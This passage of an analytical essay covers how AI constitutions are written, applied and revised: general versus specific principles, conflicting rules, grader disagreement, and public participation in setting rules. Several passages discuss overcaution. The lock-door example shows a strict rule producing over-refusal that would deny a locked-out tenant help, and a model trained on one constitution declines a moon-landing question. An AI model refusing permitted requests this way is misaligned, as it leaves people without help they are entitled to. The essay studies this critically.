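In 2023, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already asked whether a developer needs a list of rules at all, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They replaced the usual principles with the idea of doing what is best for humanity, worded in nine ways. An AI grader labeled each of 97,706 pairs of responses using one of the nine wordings, drawn at random. The researchers then trained an assistant on these labels and human comparisons for helpfulness.

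Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the broad principle almost as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual principles. A reward model trained on the broad principle also recognised ordinary harmful responses better than one trained on human choices. But specific principles gave finer control. Kundu and colleagues wanted to discourage certain statements, such as an AI insisting on its own identity. Reward models trained on the broad principle favoured the harmless answer on that subject only about 60% of the time, perhaps because its connection with humanity's good is less obvious.

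Results from He and colleagues show the risk in this approach, since rules about humanity's good were among those that produced the most disagreement. The two findings are compatible because Kundu and colleagues used only one grader. One model can apply a vague principle consistently enough to train a harmless assistant, even if another company's model applies it differently.

Kundu and colleagues saw a potentially huge problem in letting the AI decide what is good for humanity. They expected its interpretation to depend on the culture, language and period of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the model's release.

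Later work has looked for a shorter list instead of a single principle. *C3AI* (2025) narrowed Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 for training a model, keeping some broad ones, such as "Humanity First", and several on cultural sensitivity. In Li and colleagues' experiment, five rules chosen for each pair worked better than all 100, which suggests that the relevance of the rules matters more than how many there are.

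### When rules conflict

Principles on the same list can also favour different responses to the same request. If a user has a headache, "take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, or that neither did.

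The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, or no principle favoured either. Buyl and colleagues warn that reducing conflicts can leave more pairs undecided, and vice versa. Narrowing a principle makes it conflict with others less often, but it then applies to fewer pairs. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but creates new conflicts.

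When the principles did favor one response, human raters chose the other on 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These aren't error rates, because the raters weren't working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. Models asked which response they preferred also chose against the principles on some pairs in Anthropic's data: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9.3%, DeepSeek-V3 on 15.6%, and GPT-4o on only 0.65%, though GPT-4o was being compared with its own judgments of which response the principles favored.

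*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles a developer enforces can differ considerably from those it wrote down.

### One request under three rules

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant how a burglar in the story would open a front door without a key. The assistant describes in two sentences how a burglar turns the lock with a pick and a second tool. The table shows how three invented rules would apply to this response.

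| Rule | What it settles | What raters and graders could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Do not help with crime | Very little | Whether describing a burglary for a novel is helping with crime |
| Do not explain how to open a lock without its key | The user's purpose is irrelevant | Whether two general sentences amount to an explanation |
| Do not explain how to open a lock without its key, except in fiction and without usable instructions | A novel may describe the method in general terms | Whether the user is really writing a novel, and whether a reader could follow the two sentences |

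The precise rule without an exception would probably produce the most agreement, but it would also stop the assistant from helping a tenant who is locked out. Graders could agree perfectly while enforcing this over-refusal. The exception for fiction doesn't help the tenant, and it brings back some of the judgment that the precise rule removed, because one grader may believe the novelist and another may treat the novel as a common pretext. A locksmith could tell graders whether the two sentences explain enough to open a door, but knowledge of locks doesn't settle how much risk to accept for a more realistic novel.

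Adding rules also gives graders more opportunities to disagree. The benchmark in *Reasoning over Boundaries* has 103 rules for five uses of AI, including children's stories and health advice. Each use has about ten safety rules, and breaking any one makes a response unsafe. If two graders agree on each rule 98% of the time and their mismatches are independent, they will agree on all ten only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). When a response breaks no rules, almost any mismatch means one grader calls it safe and the other unsafe.

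### Who chooses the rules

When a developer writes a rule about harmful content, it decides openly whether novelists get an exception. Outsiders can then object, but far fewer people take part in the decision than when crowdworkers each applied their own standard. Raters' standards still differ, but those differences affect the policy only if the developer takes them into account.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to involve more people in writing the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, irrelevant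 and offensive statements, leaving 275.

Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it, and in effect kept those scoring above 0.723. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and passes. One supported by 95% of one group and 60% of the other scores 0.57 and fails, even though a majority of each group supports it. This prevents a large group from imposing a principle on a smaller one, but it also drops the most divisive statements, which cover the subjects where people most need a rule to settle their disagreement.

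About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the assistant should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to a 53% win rate.

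The models also responded differently to some sensitive questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists consider it real, and the other declined to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also merged and reworded the public's statements, and their participants represent only one country. The most important limit for judging harm is that they left the model to decide between conflicting principles, since people who agree that an assistant should be both helpful and safe may still disagree about what it should tell the novelist.

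### Keeping people involved

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

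The company used these differences to propose changes to its rules in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording, and kept suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a concern the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read comments from a much larger group.

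OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such revisions to individual rules as a continuing process based on public feedback and experience with released models.

Disagreement is also useful for finding faulty rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for requests where a majority of graders found fault with the responses of all five OpenAI models. This happened on 9.7% of the requests where the models' responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Some of these cases exposed real conflicts, such as between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous. The rewording experiment by He and colleagues goes further by measuring how much disagreement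 fell after the revision.

A developer can also send contested responses to people for review. In the Model Spec test, the three graders' pairwise agreement rates imply that they split on about 42% of the 5,000 responses, so people would have had to read roughly 2,080. The reviewers would still miss any mistake that all three graders made. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used the splits to examine the rules and didn't test whether human review would have improved the verdicts.

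If reviewers record their reasons, the developer can tell unclear rules from conflicts of values. In the homeschooling case, a clarification about omitted facts would help graders who want to apply the policy but read it differently. It wouldn't satisfy a reviewer who understands the policy and thinks parents should decide what their children learn. Legislatures often leave records of their debates that help courts interpret a law, but He et al. note that AI constitutions have no equivalent.

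OpenAI's survey collected some of this information. Participants ranked responses and also rated possible features from −10 (avoid) to 10 (include), according to a later OpenAI post. Suppose 60 people rate a safety warning at 1 and 40 rate it at −9. A majority wants the warning, but the average rating is −3 because the minority feels much more strongly. The developer can then see that it must override either a mild majority preference or a strong minority objection. Participants could also add their own features, but nobody else rated these, so OpenAI can't tell from the ratings how many people shared an objection that only one person wrote down.
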